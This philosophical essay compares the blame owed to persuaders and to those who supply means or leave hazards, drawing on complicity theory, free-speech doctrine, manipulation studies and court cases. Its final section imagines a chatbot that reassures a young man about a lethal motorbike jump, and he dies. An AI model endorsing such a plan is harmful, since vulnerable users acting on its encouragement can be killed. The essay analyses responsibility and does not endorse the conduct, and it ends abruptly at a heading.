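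Kutz (2007) argues in *Causeless Complicity* that accomplices need not cause anything, since the wrong would often have happened without their help or encouragement. Their guilt then needs another basis, and one suggestion is that they raise the risk of harm. Kaiserman replies that this cannot distinguish helping from trying and failing to help. Suppose a dealer sells a gun to a would-be killer, who loses it on the way home and uses a knife instead. The dealer raised the risk of a death but did not help to bring it about.

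Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that nobody can take part in a wrong without making some difference to it. The principal does this directly, while the accomplice does it by affecting what the principal does. In a killing, both contribute causally, but only the killer causes the death. Gardner also argues that we usually worry more about our own wrongs than about other people's because most of us are better placed to prevent our own. This does little to excuse a persuader, who can prevent his part in the harm by saying nothing.

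Kaiserman thinks Gardner is nearly right, but that Gardner has not explained how contributing to a death differs from causing one. On Kaiserman's account, a group of events collectively causes a result if the events were together enough for it and none was redundant. Each event in the group contributes to the result, but an event causes the result on its own only if it was enough by itself. Stopping the telegram contributed to the death in *Tally* because the brothers' determination alone left their victim a chance of escape.

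Whether something was "enough" depends on what we hold fixed, and Kaiserman holds fixed that people will not do more than we can reasonably expect of them. If a man threatens to kill you unless you injure a stranger, you have no reasonable alternative, so his threat is enough and he causes the injury. If he merely hands you a knife, you can decline to use it, so he only contributes to the injury. On this view, a free choice shows that the earlier act was not enough by itself, but the person who performed that act may still have contributed a great deal. Persuasion is normally a contribution of this sort.

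### Measuring the contributions

Kaiserman proposes a measure of how much each event contributed. Take the probability of the result given that event and the background conditions, and divide it by the sum of the corresponding probabilities for every event in the group:

contribution of X₁ = P(Y given X₁) ÷ [P(Y given X₁) + P(Y given X₂) + … + P(Y given Xₙ)]

He gives no figures for a persuader and a supplier, but we can assign some to the quarry case. Suppose that the younger man has long wanted to try the jump but owns no motorbike. The older rider talks him into it, the shop sells him a bike, and the younger man dies. His wish counts as part of the background. Suppose also that he was certain to die if he had both a bike and the resolve to jump, and certain to live otherwise.

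If bikes are easy to come by, he might have had a 90% chance of getting one, so the probability of his death given the older rider's urging is 0.9. If he had only a 30% chance of finding the resolve, the probability of his death given the sale is 0.3. The urging therefore contributed 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, and the sale 25%.

| Situation | Chance of getting a bike | Chance of finding the resolve | Contribution of the urging | Contribution of the sale |
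|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bikes common, resolve unlikely | 90% | 30% | 75% | 25% |
| Both equally likely | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Bikes scarce, resolve likely | 30% | 90% | 25% | 75% |

The measure gives more weight to whoever supplied the scarcer ingredient, whether that was a reason or a machine. Kaiserman says that, other things being equal, it makes no moral difference whether a contribution works through another person's act. If he is right, we can measure the contributions of a persuader and an unfenced drop in the same way, and harm gets no extra weight because it came about through persuasion.

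We should not take the percentages too literally, because they depend on how many causes we list. Suppose we count the younger man's wish as a third cause, and assume he had only an even chance of having it and would never have jumped without it. In the first row of the table, the urging then falls from 75% to about 52% and the sale from 25% to about 17%, while the wish accounts for about 31%, even though neither the older rider nor the shop assistant has done anything different. But the urging still contributes three times as much as the sale, so the measure seems safer for comparing two contributors than for saying how much of a death either one is responsible for.

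Kaiserman thinks accomplice liability ignores how much each person contributed to a crime. English judges have suggested, for example, that a person could be guilty of murder for saying "oh goody" on hearing of a plan to kill. Kaiserman wants the criminal law to use degrees of contribution instead. He would create a new crime of contributing to a death, with longer sentences for larger contributions. It would also apply to someone who intentionally encouraged a suicide.

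### Full blame for someone else's act

On Kaiserman's account, persuaders are normally only partly responsible. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues that a persuader can be fully to blame, and illustrates this with two killings. In the first, Stringer shoots at Mouzone, knowing that the shot has an 80% chance of killing him, and Mouzone dies. In the second, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the partner of a violent man called Omar, who believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth because he wants Mouzone dead and knows there is an 80% chance that Omar will kill him. Omar could resist his desire for revenge, but he freely acts on it and kills Mouzone.

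Blomberg points out that even a gunman directly controls only his own decisions and movements. Once Stringer has pulled the trigger, he no longer controls what happens. We still blame him for the death, because he intended it, foresaw it and brought it about in roughly the way he expected. All of this is equally true if he instead persuades Omar to fire the gun. Omar is also fully to blame, but this doesn't reduce Stringer's blame, because blame isn't a fixed amount that people must divide between them.

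Some philosophers would reply that a bullet is more dependable than a man, since Omar might have noticed a police car and gone home. Blomberg answers that foresight matters more than dependability. Someone who deliberately kills with an elaborate contraption that could have failed at twenty points is no less a murderer. The law tends to treat intended results the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a common-law maxim that no harm is too remote if the defendant intended it. Du Bois-Pedain sensibly explains that we excuse people for harm they could not foresee because they had no reason to hold back, but someone trying to bring about a death already has reason enough to stop.

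The argument is convincing for persuaders like Stringer, if one accepts that people can deserve blame for results as well as for attempts. Unlike Stringer, the older rider wants the jump to succeed. Blomberg thinks that someone who carelessly leads another person to do wrong can be responsible for that wrong but, like careless people generally, is not fully to blame. Even for Stringer, the argument shows only that persuasion is as bad as shooting, though Blomberg mentions a possible further wrong, that Stringer may also have corrupted Omar by making him a murderer.

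Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, considers whether someone who exploits another person's carelessness to cause harm also wrongs the careless person. A construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal drives it and wrecks some property. The worker may owe compensation for damage he never wanted. Bazargan-Forward argues that the vandal has wronged the worker as well as the property owners, by exploiting the worker's mistake for an end the worker rejects and so making him answerable for the damage. If the worker had forgotten the parking brake and a gale had pushed the bulldozer into a wall, he would have been just as answerable, but nobody would have wronged him.

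On this view, we can say that the second actor usually behaves worse than the first without claiming that responsibility fades as it passes through another person. Bazargan-Forward considers a simpler explanation, that the first actor usually takes a smaller risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the vandal will take the bulldozer if the worker leaves the keys, and a 50% chance that she will do damage if she takes it. The worker then creates a 25% risk of damage, and the vandal creates a 50% risk. But the first actor can also take the larger risk. Suppose instead that the keys are 95% likely to attract an expert vandal, who is 95% likely to do damage, and 5% likely to attract a timid one, who is 5% likely to do damage. If the timid vandal comes and does the damage, the worker created a risk of about 90%, while the timid vandal created a risk of only 5%.

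Bazargan-Forward leaves open whether it matters that the first actor motivated the second or merely gave him the means. But his argument suggests that suppliers will more often have a grievance against the second actor for making them answerable for what he did, because persuaders usually want the act they urge and suppliers often don't. The worker can complain about the vandal because he rejects what she did, but Stringer cannot complain that Omar has made him answerable for a death he wanted. This grievance is hard to extend to self-harm, however. The younger man does not obviously wrong anyone by dying at the quarry, so he has not drawn the older rider into a wrong against someone else.

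### How criminal law grades the roles

Legal systems disagree about whether talking someone into a crime is worse than helping with it. Under section 26 of the German Criminal Code, an instigator, who intentionally gets another person to commit an intentional unlawful act, faces the same punishment as the perpetrator. Section 27 requires a reduced sentence, set under section 49, for an aider, who intentionally helps with such an act. The aider's maximum is three quarters of the perpetrator's, so ten years becomes seven and a half. If the perpetrator faces life imprisonment, the aider faces three to fifteen years.

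Both sections require intention, so the lower penalty for aiders does not simply reflect a more innocent state of mind. German lawyers also hold that nobody can instigate a person who has already firmly decided on the crime, and that someone who only strengthens that person's resolve is at most an aider. Whether encouragement counts as instigation therefore depends on whether it produced the decision or only supported it. If the quarry jump were a crime, the older rider's encouragement would be as hard to classify under these rules as it was on Foot's test.

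German law can even treat someone who induces a crime as a perpetrator in his own right. Blomberg describes a doctrine called "the perpetrator behind the perpetrator", which could apply to Stringer if he framed Mouzone and Omar then killed Mouzone. Blomberg believes Stringer would go free in Germany, the United States and Sweden if he told Omar the truth, even though he could foresee the killing equally well.

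Under section 2 of Title 18 of the US Code, anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal crime is punishable as a principal, like the person who commits it. England's Accessories and Abettors Act of 1861 has a similar rule. Judges can often take a minor role into account at sentencing, but Kaiserman notes that in England a person who helps with a murder receives the same mandatory life sentence as the killer.

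Even where the penalties match, the required mental state may favour suppliers. Kadish explains that California requires proof that an accomplice meant to further the crime, while English law can accept knowledge that the help will further it. Kaiserman describes a dealer who sells a gun to a man she knows is planning a murder, but who doesn't care whether he carries it out. She is an accomplice in England but probably not under the Californian rule. An inducer can seldom claim a similar lack of intent, because people rarely urge a crime they don't want to happen.

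### Inducement and passive provision

American courts have drawn similar lines for companies with millions of users. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), film and music companies sued two distributors of free file-sharing software. The Supreme Court held that a company is liable for its users' copyright infringement if it distributes a product to promote infringement, as shown by its statements or other active steps. The distributors had courted former users of Napster, a service notorious for infringement, and had not tried to filter out copyrighted files. Knowing that some users would infringe would not alone have made them liable.

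In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding and abetting the attack. They alleged that the companies knew the group was using their sites and that their algorithms recommended the group's material to people likely to be interested. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It reasoned that the algorithms matched all kinds of content to users in the same way, and that the companies' failure to remove the group was passive. It found that the relatives had not shown that the companies consciously took part in the attack.

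In *Cox v. Sony*, record companies sued Cox, an internet provider, over its subscribers' file sharing. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), a monitoring company had issued more than 160,000 notices linking subscribers' addresses to suspected infringement. Cox had sent warnings and suspended service, but the record companies considered this inadequate. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox and overturned a billion-dollar verdict. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that contributory infringement requires intent, which can be shown only by proving that the company induced the infringement or that its service is tailored to infringement.

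The record companies had no evidence that Cox promoted infringement, as IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026) reports. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but would have kept some other routes to liability, including one for material contribution, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026). (AIPLA is an association of intellectual property lawyers.)

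In these copyright cases, inducement matters because it proves that the company intended infringement. Under *Cox*, building a service for infringement is equally good proof. These rulings therefore give no reason to treat an inducer as worse than a supplier when both intend the harm, though they do distinguish both from a supplier who merely knows about it. They also have little bearing on careless suppliers of dangerous things, because negligence law does not require intent and has its own rules on when a later choice is a superseding cause.

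### When the supplier wants the harm too

Suppose two people want the same woman dead. One talks a wavering man into killing her. The other finds a man who has already decided to kill her and sells him a gun so that he can. Several reasons for thinking the inducer worse no longer apply. Because the seller wants her dead, Kadish's concern for lawful commerce does not protect him, and he cannot complain that the killer drew him into something he rejects. If nobody else would have sold the gun, his sale may have contributed as much as the persuasion or more, as in the third row of the motorbike table.

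The inducer still differs from the seller because he supplied the reason for the killing. The seller's customer had made up his mind before they met, whereas the inducer helped to produce the killer's decision. German law reflects this difference by reducing the penalty for aiders but not for inducers, and Hart and Honoré put inducement in a separate category. The difference matters most if the killer would never otherwise have considered the crime, and very little if he was about to decide on it anyway.

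Blomberg's further wrong also still applies. The inducer has made a murderer of someone who might have gone home, whereas the seller's customer had already chosen murder, even if he lacked the means. In that sense the persuaded killer is a second victim. This reason does not apply when the persuaded person harms only himself. He is already the victim, and counting the damage persuasion did to him on top of his death would risk counting the same loss twice.

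The German scale gives some idea of how much more severely a legislature thought inducing should be punished than aiding. For fixed-term sentences, an inducer's maximum is four thirds of an aider's. That ratio applies to the punishment of people, so it doesn't show that a death caused through persuasion counts as one and a third deaths. Nor does it support ranking persuaders above the makers of hazards, because German law punishes a man who digs a pit in order to kill someone, and succeeds, as a perpetrator, and it punishes an inducer the same way.

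## The argument that persuasion should count for less

A well-known argument about free speech would rank persuaders well below people who leave hazards unguarded. On this argument, a government may order the landowner to fence the quarry because walkers fall in, but it may not silence the older rider because younger men find him convincing and jump. The argument is about which deaths a government may cite to justify a law, and it does not imply that the riders' deaths matter less than the walkers'.

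### Reasons and means

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon made the argument in his 1972 article "A Theory of Freedom of Expression". He called its central rule the Millian principle, after John Stuart Mill. Under this rule, governments may not cite two kinds of harm to justify restricting speech. One is the harm people suffer by coming to hold false beliefs. The other is the harm people do because speech led them to think the act was worth doing, provided the speech contributed in no other way.

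Scanlon imagined an inventor who hates mankind and discovers how to make nerve gas from household materials. The law could stop him from handing out the recipe, because it would give readers the ability to kill. Scanlon contrasted this with one sane adult advising another to rob a bank. If the second adult acts on the advice, Scanlon held, the law cannot hold the adviser responsible for the robbery or make the advice itself a crime, even if the adviser also argued for robbing one bank in particular. That might change if the adviser supplied tools or crucial information, was giving an order to a subordinate, or knew or ought to have known that his listener was a child or legally incompetent.

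His reasoning resembles Hart and Honoré's view of the free, deliberate and informed act. The robber has considered the adviser's reasons and judged them good enough, so his own judgement supersedes the adviser's contribution.

The principle also depends on a view about legitimate government. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"* explain that citizens must be able to accept the state's authority while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. Someone who sees himself this way can accept that the state will punish him for robbing a bank, but he cannot let it stop him from hearing the case for robbery, because he would then lose the grounds for deciding whether to obey the law. So the principle limits the state's authority and does not depend on the adviser having a right to speak.

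In effect, Scanlon gave some deaths a weight of zero, but only when a government tries to justify restricting speech. They still count in full in other decisions, such as whether to pay for a helpline.

The lecture notes question whether we can always separate reasons from means. Telling a robber that a bank has lax security gives him a reason to choose it and also helps him rob it. The older rider's assurance that the run-up is long enough is likewise both encouragement and technical advice. The notes also question whether we really think the adviser is less responsible than the getaway driver.

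American law often does not discount harms caused by persuasion. The Model Penal Code, a draft criminal code that many states have drawn on, makes it a crime to encourage someone to commit a specific offence with the aim that they commit it. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on encouraging or inducing illegal immigration, after reading it to cover only deliberate solicitation or facilitation of particular unlawful acts. The adviser in Scanlon's example, who tells someone to rob a bank, would probably be criminally liable in most states if he meant his advice seriously.

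### Scanlon's retreat and Strauss's version

Scanlon gave up the principle as a general rule in a second article in 1979. As he explained in *Comment on Shiffrin's Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech* (2011), one reason was that the principle would undermine legitimate justifications for laws against false advertising.

In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?* (2011), T. M. Scanlon traced the mistake in his earlier theory to the assumption that any justification for restricting speech must treat listeners as responsible for their own beliefs. He now starts from people's interests as speakers, audiences and third parties, and asks whether a proposed government power would threaten them. A power to suppress political speech because it misleads voters clearly would, but a power to punish false advertising may not, and may even help people make good decisions.

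Scanlon still thinks the principle is right for public debate about how we govern ourselves. He once derived it from a general claim about responsibility, but he now bases it on which laws best protect people's interests. That makes it a poor defence for the older rider. If the law treats listeners as responsible for their beliefs because governments would abuse the power to correct them, we can't infer from this how much blame a persuader deserves.

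The legal scholar David Strauss revived the appeal to autonomy in 1991, in "Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* quotes his "persuasion principle", which forbids a government to suppress speech on the grounds that it is likely to persuade people to do something the government considers harmful. Strauss compared this kind of suppression to lying, because a censor who hides an argument from people controls what they do in much the same way as a liar, by interfering with the information they reason from.

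Strauss used "persuasion" to mean an appeal to reason, so his principle does not protect everything that influences a listener. According to Harvard Political Review's *The Persuasion Principle in Campus Speech*, he excluded false statements of fact, because they deceive, and incitement to immediate crime, because it does not allow for rational deliberation. He also held that the government may override the principle when the speech's consequences are harmful enough.

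The comparison with lying also counts against some persuaders. If a censor wrongs people by interfering with their reasoning, so does anyone who tricks them into acting. An older rider who tells a man that the run-up is long enough, knowing that it is too short, wrongs him in roughly the same way that a censor wrongs the public. Strauss conceded that his principle addresses only wrongs by governments and gives too little weight to comparable wrongs by private people.

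### Four American cases

American courts have come close to adopting Scanlon's distinction between reasons and means. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a Ku Klux Klan leader had told a rally that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government went on suppressing white people. An Ohio court convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating crime or violence as a means of political reform, and the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. It held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. The Ohio law was invalid because it also applied to people who merely argued that violence was justified.

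Mill had made a similar distinction, in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A newspaper may accuse corn dealers of starving the poor, but the law may punish someone for making the same accusation to an excited mob outside a dealer's house. Newspaper readers have time to think it over and to hear the dealers' reply.

*State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) concerned private speech about suicide. William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse in Minnesota, sought out suicidal people online, posed as a suicidal young woman and made suicide pacts he did not intend to keep. Two of the people he wrote to, a man in England and a student in Canada, killed themselves. A judge convicted him under a state law against intentionally advising, encouraging or assisting a suicide.

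The Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the bans on advising and encouraging suicide. It agreed that the state had a compelling interest in preserving life, but found the two words broad enough to cover general discussion of suicide, including moral views about it. It also refused to hold that Melchert-Dinkel's lies took his speech outside the First Amendment. It upheld the ban on assisting suicide, which it interpreted as giving a particular person what he needs to end his life, and it accepted that words alone can do this. The trial judge then found that Melchert-Dinkel had assisted the Englishman's suicide.

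The court was reviewing a statute that applied to everyone in Minnesota, including people who talk honestly with a dying friend. It was not judging blame, and its ruling would be strange if it were, since the lies and false pacts seem at least as bad as the assistance.

In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, Massachusetts prosecutors relied on the ordinary law of manslaughter. Michelle Carter was 17 in 2014, when her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, killed himself at 18. He had attempted suicide before, and she had repeatedly pressed him by text to stop putting it off. During the fatal attempt he became frightened and stopped, and she told him over the phone to go back. She knew he had done so but called nobody.

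A judge convicted Carter of involuntary manslaughter. He reasoned that Roy had broken the chain of events Roy himself had begun, and that Carter's instruction and her failure to get help caused his death. On Foot's test, she restarted a sequence that had stopped, so she did harm. In 2019 the state's highest court upheld the conviction. It held that the First Amendment does not protect speech integral to a crime, and that she had overpowered the will of a vulnerable person. It distinguished her conduct from honest discussion of end-of-life choices. The evidence for the instruction was thin, however, because nobody recorded the call and the prosecution relied mainly on a message Carter later sent to a friend.

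*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) concerned liability for supplying the means to commit a crime, in this case *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that Paladin published. James Perry used it when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland in 1993. The boy's father, who wanted the boy's money, had hired him. Relatives of the victims sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders, and a federal appeals court allowed the suit to proceed. It reasoned that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy, but that detailed instructions for murder are a form of assistance, even in print. The ruling depended heavily on Paladin's unusual concession, for the purposes of the motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. The court also noted that *Hit Man* encouraged readers to overcome their scruples, in addition to teaching them technique.

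Minnesota's distinction between encouraging and assisting is close to Scanlon's between reasons and means, and *Paladin* fits it too. *Carter* is closer to his exception for orders. Carter was also not contributing to a public debate, which helped the prosecution. Weinstein (2011), in *Participatory Democracy as the Central Value of American Free Speech Doctrine*, explains that the strongest American protection applies mainly to "public discourse", meaning speech on matters of public concern or in settings such as books, films, the internet and public forums. A phone call between two teenagers is well outside that category, but it is less clear whether private online conversations are, and chatbot companies have raised free-speech defences.

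### When the listener is not in control

Scanlon and Strauss both had in mind a listener who can weigh what he hears. Philosophers of manipulation try to define when someone has interfered with that ability. On one common view, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, as a subliminal message would. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions go wrong by the manipulator's own standards, for example by making him fear something the manipulator thinks harmless. Others emphasise pressure that falls short of a threat, such as nagging or emotional blackmail. Moti Gorin argued in 2014 that people can manipulate others even by giving them good reasons, if they give those reasons only because they will work.

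The older rider could fit any of these accounts. Getting the younger man drunk first would bypass his judgement. If the older rider thinks the run-up is too short but says it is long enough, he is a manipulator in Noggle's sense. Telling the younger man he will regret backing out is mild pressure. If the older rider believes the jump is safe and explains why, it is hard to call him a manipulator, even if he turns out to be wrong.

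The argument from autonomy most clearly fails to protect the persuader in cases of deception. If a man jumps to his death because someone lied to him about the distance, he agreed only to the shorter jump he was told about. *Deception and the First Amendment* (2006) points out that theories of free speech based on autonomy tend to support restrictions on deception, at least when the restrictions protect the autonomy of the people deceived.

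The argument is also weaker when persuasion is private and repeated. A persuader who talks to the same person every night learns which words move him. Defenders of free speech usually rely on other speakers to answer bad arguments, but nobody else sees months of private messages between two people.

Some listeners have little control even if the speaker is honest and gentle. Scanlon made an exception for children and people who are legally incompetent, but a similar problem arises with many other adults. A man with the delusion that his neighbours are poisoning him may reason well about what to do next, so a speaker can lead him towards violence just by agreeing with him. Someone in a suicidal crisis may decide within an hour on something he would reject a week later. In such cases it matters a great deal whether the speaker knew, or should have known, the listener's state.

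### How a manipulator's intentions change blame

Two groups of psychologists have tested how manipulation affects ordinary judgements of blame. Phillips and Shaw (2015), in *Manipulating morality*, told 78 people about factory workers who raid a village for food and kill innocent people during a shortage. The workers' own government has caused the shortage by destroying food stores, either deliberately, to provoke the raid, or by accident. The workers know nothing about the plot and face the same shortage in both versions. Participants nevertheless blamed them less when the government had planned the raid. Average agreement that the workers deserved blame was 4.35 in that version and 5.32 in the accidental one, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations.

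In a second study, with 334 people, the government always plotted a raid on one particular village, and the workers attacked either that village or a different one. Participants blamed the workers slightly less for attacking the intended village (3.89 against 4.27, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations). They blamed the government almost the same amount in both versions, so they do not seem to have been dividing up a fixed amount of blame, which fits Blomberg's view.

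In later studies, Phillips and Shaw found that the change in blame came with a change in causal judgement. People were more willing to agree that a manipulator "made" someone act when the manipulator had intended the act, but they did not rate the person's circumstances as a stronger cause.

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tested which features of manipulation matter. They ran seven experiments, each with 480 participants and the same six stories, in which a chain of events ends in someone's death. In one story, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops something into a cup of coffee far below. A businessman at the table jumps up and knocks it over, and a man falls and dies.

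Participants rated how responsible the first and second person each were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table below uses "the tourist" and "the businessman" for the corresponding people in all six stories. The ratings come from versions in which the businessman meant to kill Cedric. The first figure in each pair is the rating without the added feature.

| What the tourist adds | Businessman's responsibility | Tourist's responsibility |
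|---|---|---|
| He intends the businessman to jump up, where before he only foresaw it | 5.83 → 5.47 | 3.86 → 4.95 |
| He also intends Cedric's death, where before he only foresaw it | 5.44 → 4.87 | 5.13 → 6.11 |
| He uses a drug that makes the businessman want to kill, where before he relied on the threat of a scalding | 5.42 → 3.63 | 5.90 → 6.50 |

In an earlier experiment, whether the tourist foresaw the businessman's reaction made no significant difference to the businessman's rating. Whether the tourist intended the reaction had a small effect, and using a drug to bypass the businessman's reasoning had a much larger one. Across all versions of the stories, partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in ratings a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, was .02 for intention and .13 for the drug. Of the three changes in the table, only the drug brought the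 businessman's rating below the midpoint of the scale.

The stories about the raid and the coffee don't involve persuasion. But an ordinary persuader gives people reasons rather than drugging them, so he is more like the tourist in the first two rows. If people judge persuasion the same way, they will excuse a persuaded killer only a little.

### The calm adviser

Responsibility may be a matter of degree, with a persuader bearing more of it the less control his listener has. On this view, Scanlon's adviser deserves his favourable treatment when he talks to a sane adult with time to think, but less so if he lies or applies pressure. If he talks a small child over the edge of the quarry, he is no better than a man who pushes her. The view also explains why Carter's final instruction, to a frightened boy who had just stopped, seems much worse than a general remark in favour of a right to die.

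But the graded view has trouble with a calm adviser who urges a terrible act. Imagine he spends several weeks persuading a woman to poison her rich uncle and give her inheritance to a children's hospital. He tells her only the truth, answers her objections patiently, and advises her to sleep on it. She does, and then she kills her uncle. She had about as much control over her decision as anyone ever has, so the graded view assigns the adviser very little responsibility. Yet he seems at least as bad as someone who got the same result by nagging. Stringer also told Omar only the truth, and that hardly seems to excuse him.

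The ratings in the last row of the table support this judgement. When the tourist used the drug, the businessman's responsibility fell by 1.79 points, but the tourist's rose by only 0.60. Participants already held the tourist highly responsible when the businessman had made up his own mind. (The tourist's rating was close to the top of the scale, so it could not have risen much further.)

The graded view is mistaken because it leaves out who suffers the harm. The uncle never agreed to anything, and he has much the same complaint against the adviser whether his niece was lucid or drugged. How much control she had affects how much she is to blame and whether the adviser also wronged her, but it does little to reduce the wrong he did to the uncle.

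The case is different when the listener is also the victim. If the younger man understood the odds and thought the thrill worth the risk, he has much less reason to complain than if the older rider had deceived him. The argument for blaming persuaders less is therefore strongest when listeners harm only themselves, and it weakens as listeners have less control over their decisions. It will seldom greatly reduce the blame for persuading someone to commit suicide, because the crisis that makes a person want to die may also impair their control over the decision.

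A judgement about blame does not settle what the state may ban. If the adviser had published his arguments in a book, hoping that some reader would act on them, he might deserve a lot of blame for a resulting murder. *Brandenburg* would probably still protect the book, and a government that could suppress it could also suppress a fair amount of moral philosophy. Ordering a landowner to build a fence gives a government no comparable power over what people hear. The law therefore has good reason to be more cautious about restricting persuaders than owners of hazards, even when the persuaders have behaved worse.

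The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a legal right to free speech may justifiably protect speech that nobody has a moral right to make, because letting states restrict it can be too risky. Philosophers disagree about how far the moral right extends. The British Academy's *Should we ban dangerous speech?* reports that most of those who write about dangerous speech think the right to free speech protects it, perhaps with some exceptions. In *Setting Fire to Reason*, Howard (2026) uses incitement as his main example to argue that the duties we owe one another limit the right itself. He adds that turning those limits into law is complicated and depends partly on the risk of government abuse. On an approach like his, the older rider could have had a duty to keep quiet even if no legislature should make his advice a crime.

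## Whether an AI system is a persuader or a hazard its maker built

Suppose the younger man at the quarry has no older friend to ask, so he turns to a chatbot. He describes his plan and his doubts, receives in reply the same assurances that the older rider gave, and jumps to his death.

This death is hard to place among the earlier cases. If the chatbot is an agent, it can encourage people as the older rider did, but it may not be something anyone can blame. If it is a product, it is a hazard even though it produces sentences, and only the company that built it can be responsible.

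The dilemma is less serious than it looks, because it treats three separate questions as one: whether the replies encouraged the younger man, whether the system has aims or knowledge that would make it a wrongdoer, and what the company intended, foresaw or ignored.

### Encouragement without a culprit

Whether the replies encouraged the younger man depends almost entirely on him. Hart and Honoré's criteria for inducement concern what the listener understood and how he came to decide, so a chatbot's output can meet them whether or not the chatbot understands or intends anything. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* similarly argues that a machine companion that can only simulate care may still shape a user's decisions as if it could care.

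A sign at the edge reading "Jump, you won't regret it" might also sway the younger man, but a person chose the sign's words. Nobody at the company chose the chatbot's words, and they addressed his particular doubts, which a sign couldn't do. So the chatbot resembles the older rider in adapting to the victim and affecting his decision, but not clearly in intention.

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can have intentions. Woollard sets out both sides in a discussion of driverless cars in *The New Trolley Problem*. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue that an agent must act for reasons, which requires beliefs and desires, and that these require consciousness, which present machines lack. Christian List replies that companies have beliefs and desires in the sense that matters, although they are not conscious. He thinks engineers could build a car that makes moral judgements and is responsible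 for what it does. Sven Nyholm suspects that for some robots there is no settled answer and people will have to decide how to regard them.

We can judge the company without settling that dispute. If a company built a chatbot in order to drive desperate people to suicide, it would be a killer using the chatbot as a weapon. A reckless company might want only agreeable replies, discover in testing that the chatbot also endorses dangerous plans, and release it anyway. That company would resemble a man who digs a pit across a path he knows walkers use. A careful company that tested thoroughly but missed a rare failure is closer to a landowner whose well-kept fence gave way. In all three cases, the younger man could have read the same words and jumped for the same reasons.

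A chatbot can therefore be both a persuader to its user and a hazard that its maker built. Anyone who wants harm from persuasion to carry extra weight has to say which feature of persuasion justifies it. If it is the persuader's intent, like the older rider's wish that the younger man should jump, most chatbot cases lack it. If it is how easily the older rider could have kept quiet, they lack that too, because preventing harmful replies takes testing and upkeep, much as a fence does. But if it is persuasion's effect on the victim's judgement, that may be fully present in chatbot cases.

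### Which objections to doing harm apply to machines

Kamm distinguishes reasons based on the victim's status from reasons based on the agent's point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a machine can violate a victim's status just as a person can, but it may have no point of view.

Woollard shows why some prohibition must carry over. In a case adapted from Kamm, a driverless car is taking a patient to hospital along a narrow road where a pedestrian lies trapped. The patient will die if the car stops, and the pedestrian will die if it doesn't. The car should obviously stop. But if it were merely a natural force, like rain or lightning, it would not infringe anyone's rights, and the pedestrian would have no complaint about the car itself.

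Perhaps the pedestrian's complaint is against a person who acts through the car. Quinn's train passenger, who lets a train run a man over because he wants it to carry him to a rescue, acts through the train. Quinn required that the agent control the object and intend the action by which the object does harm. The passenger doesn't want the man dead, but he does want the train to keep going. A company comes quite close to this if it knows its chatbot endorses dangerous plans and leaves it alone because agreeable chatbots keep their users, but not if it has tried and failed to stop such replies.

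Woollard doubts that control and intention are the right test for whether someone does harm or only allows it. A man who sees a log rolling towards his enemy and gladly chooses not to block it has both control and intention, but he only allows the harm. A driver who is too frightened to swerve when his car skids towards a pedestrian doesn't intend the car to carry on, yet we treat him as having run her over because we regard the car as an extension of his body. Nobody has quite that relation to a driverless car. Woollard concludes that we may need new conventions about who counts as doing what the car does, and that adopting them would be a legitimate extension of morality. Chatbots seem harder still, since the company trains the system but the user steers the conversation.

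Her argument has a more surprising consequence for *allowing* harm. She bases the freedom to allow harm on people's ownership of their bodies and belongings, and an empty driverless car has no such claim. The philosopher Geoff Keeling imagined a driverless car that could save a crowd from a skidding motorcyclist by driving into him, and thought requiring this would be too demanding. Woollard sets aside whether hitting the motorcyclist is permissible, but disagrees that requiring it would demand too much. She points out that nobody's body is put to use if the car is empty, and that programmers have to choose some response anyway, so choosing this one takes no extra work.

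The same applies to chatbots, up to a point. A stranger who overhears the younger man's plan has his own life to lead, but a chatbot doesn't. Requiring a chatbot to discourage the jump places some burden on the company and, if it alerts other people, reduces the user's privacy, but nobody has to interrupt their own life to help. So the moral difference between urging a man to jump and failing to discourage him is probably smaller for a machine than for a person. Ordinary judgements may already reflect this. *Robots in the moral loop* summarises experiments in which people blamed humans more for harmful action and robots more for harmful inaction.

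### The responsibility gap

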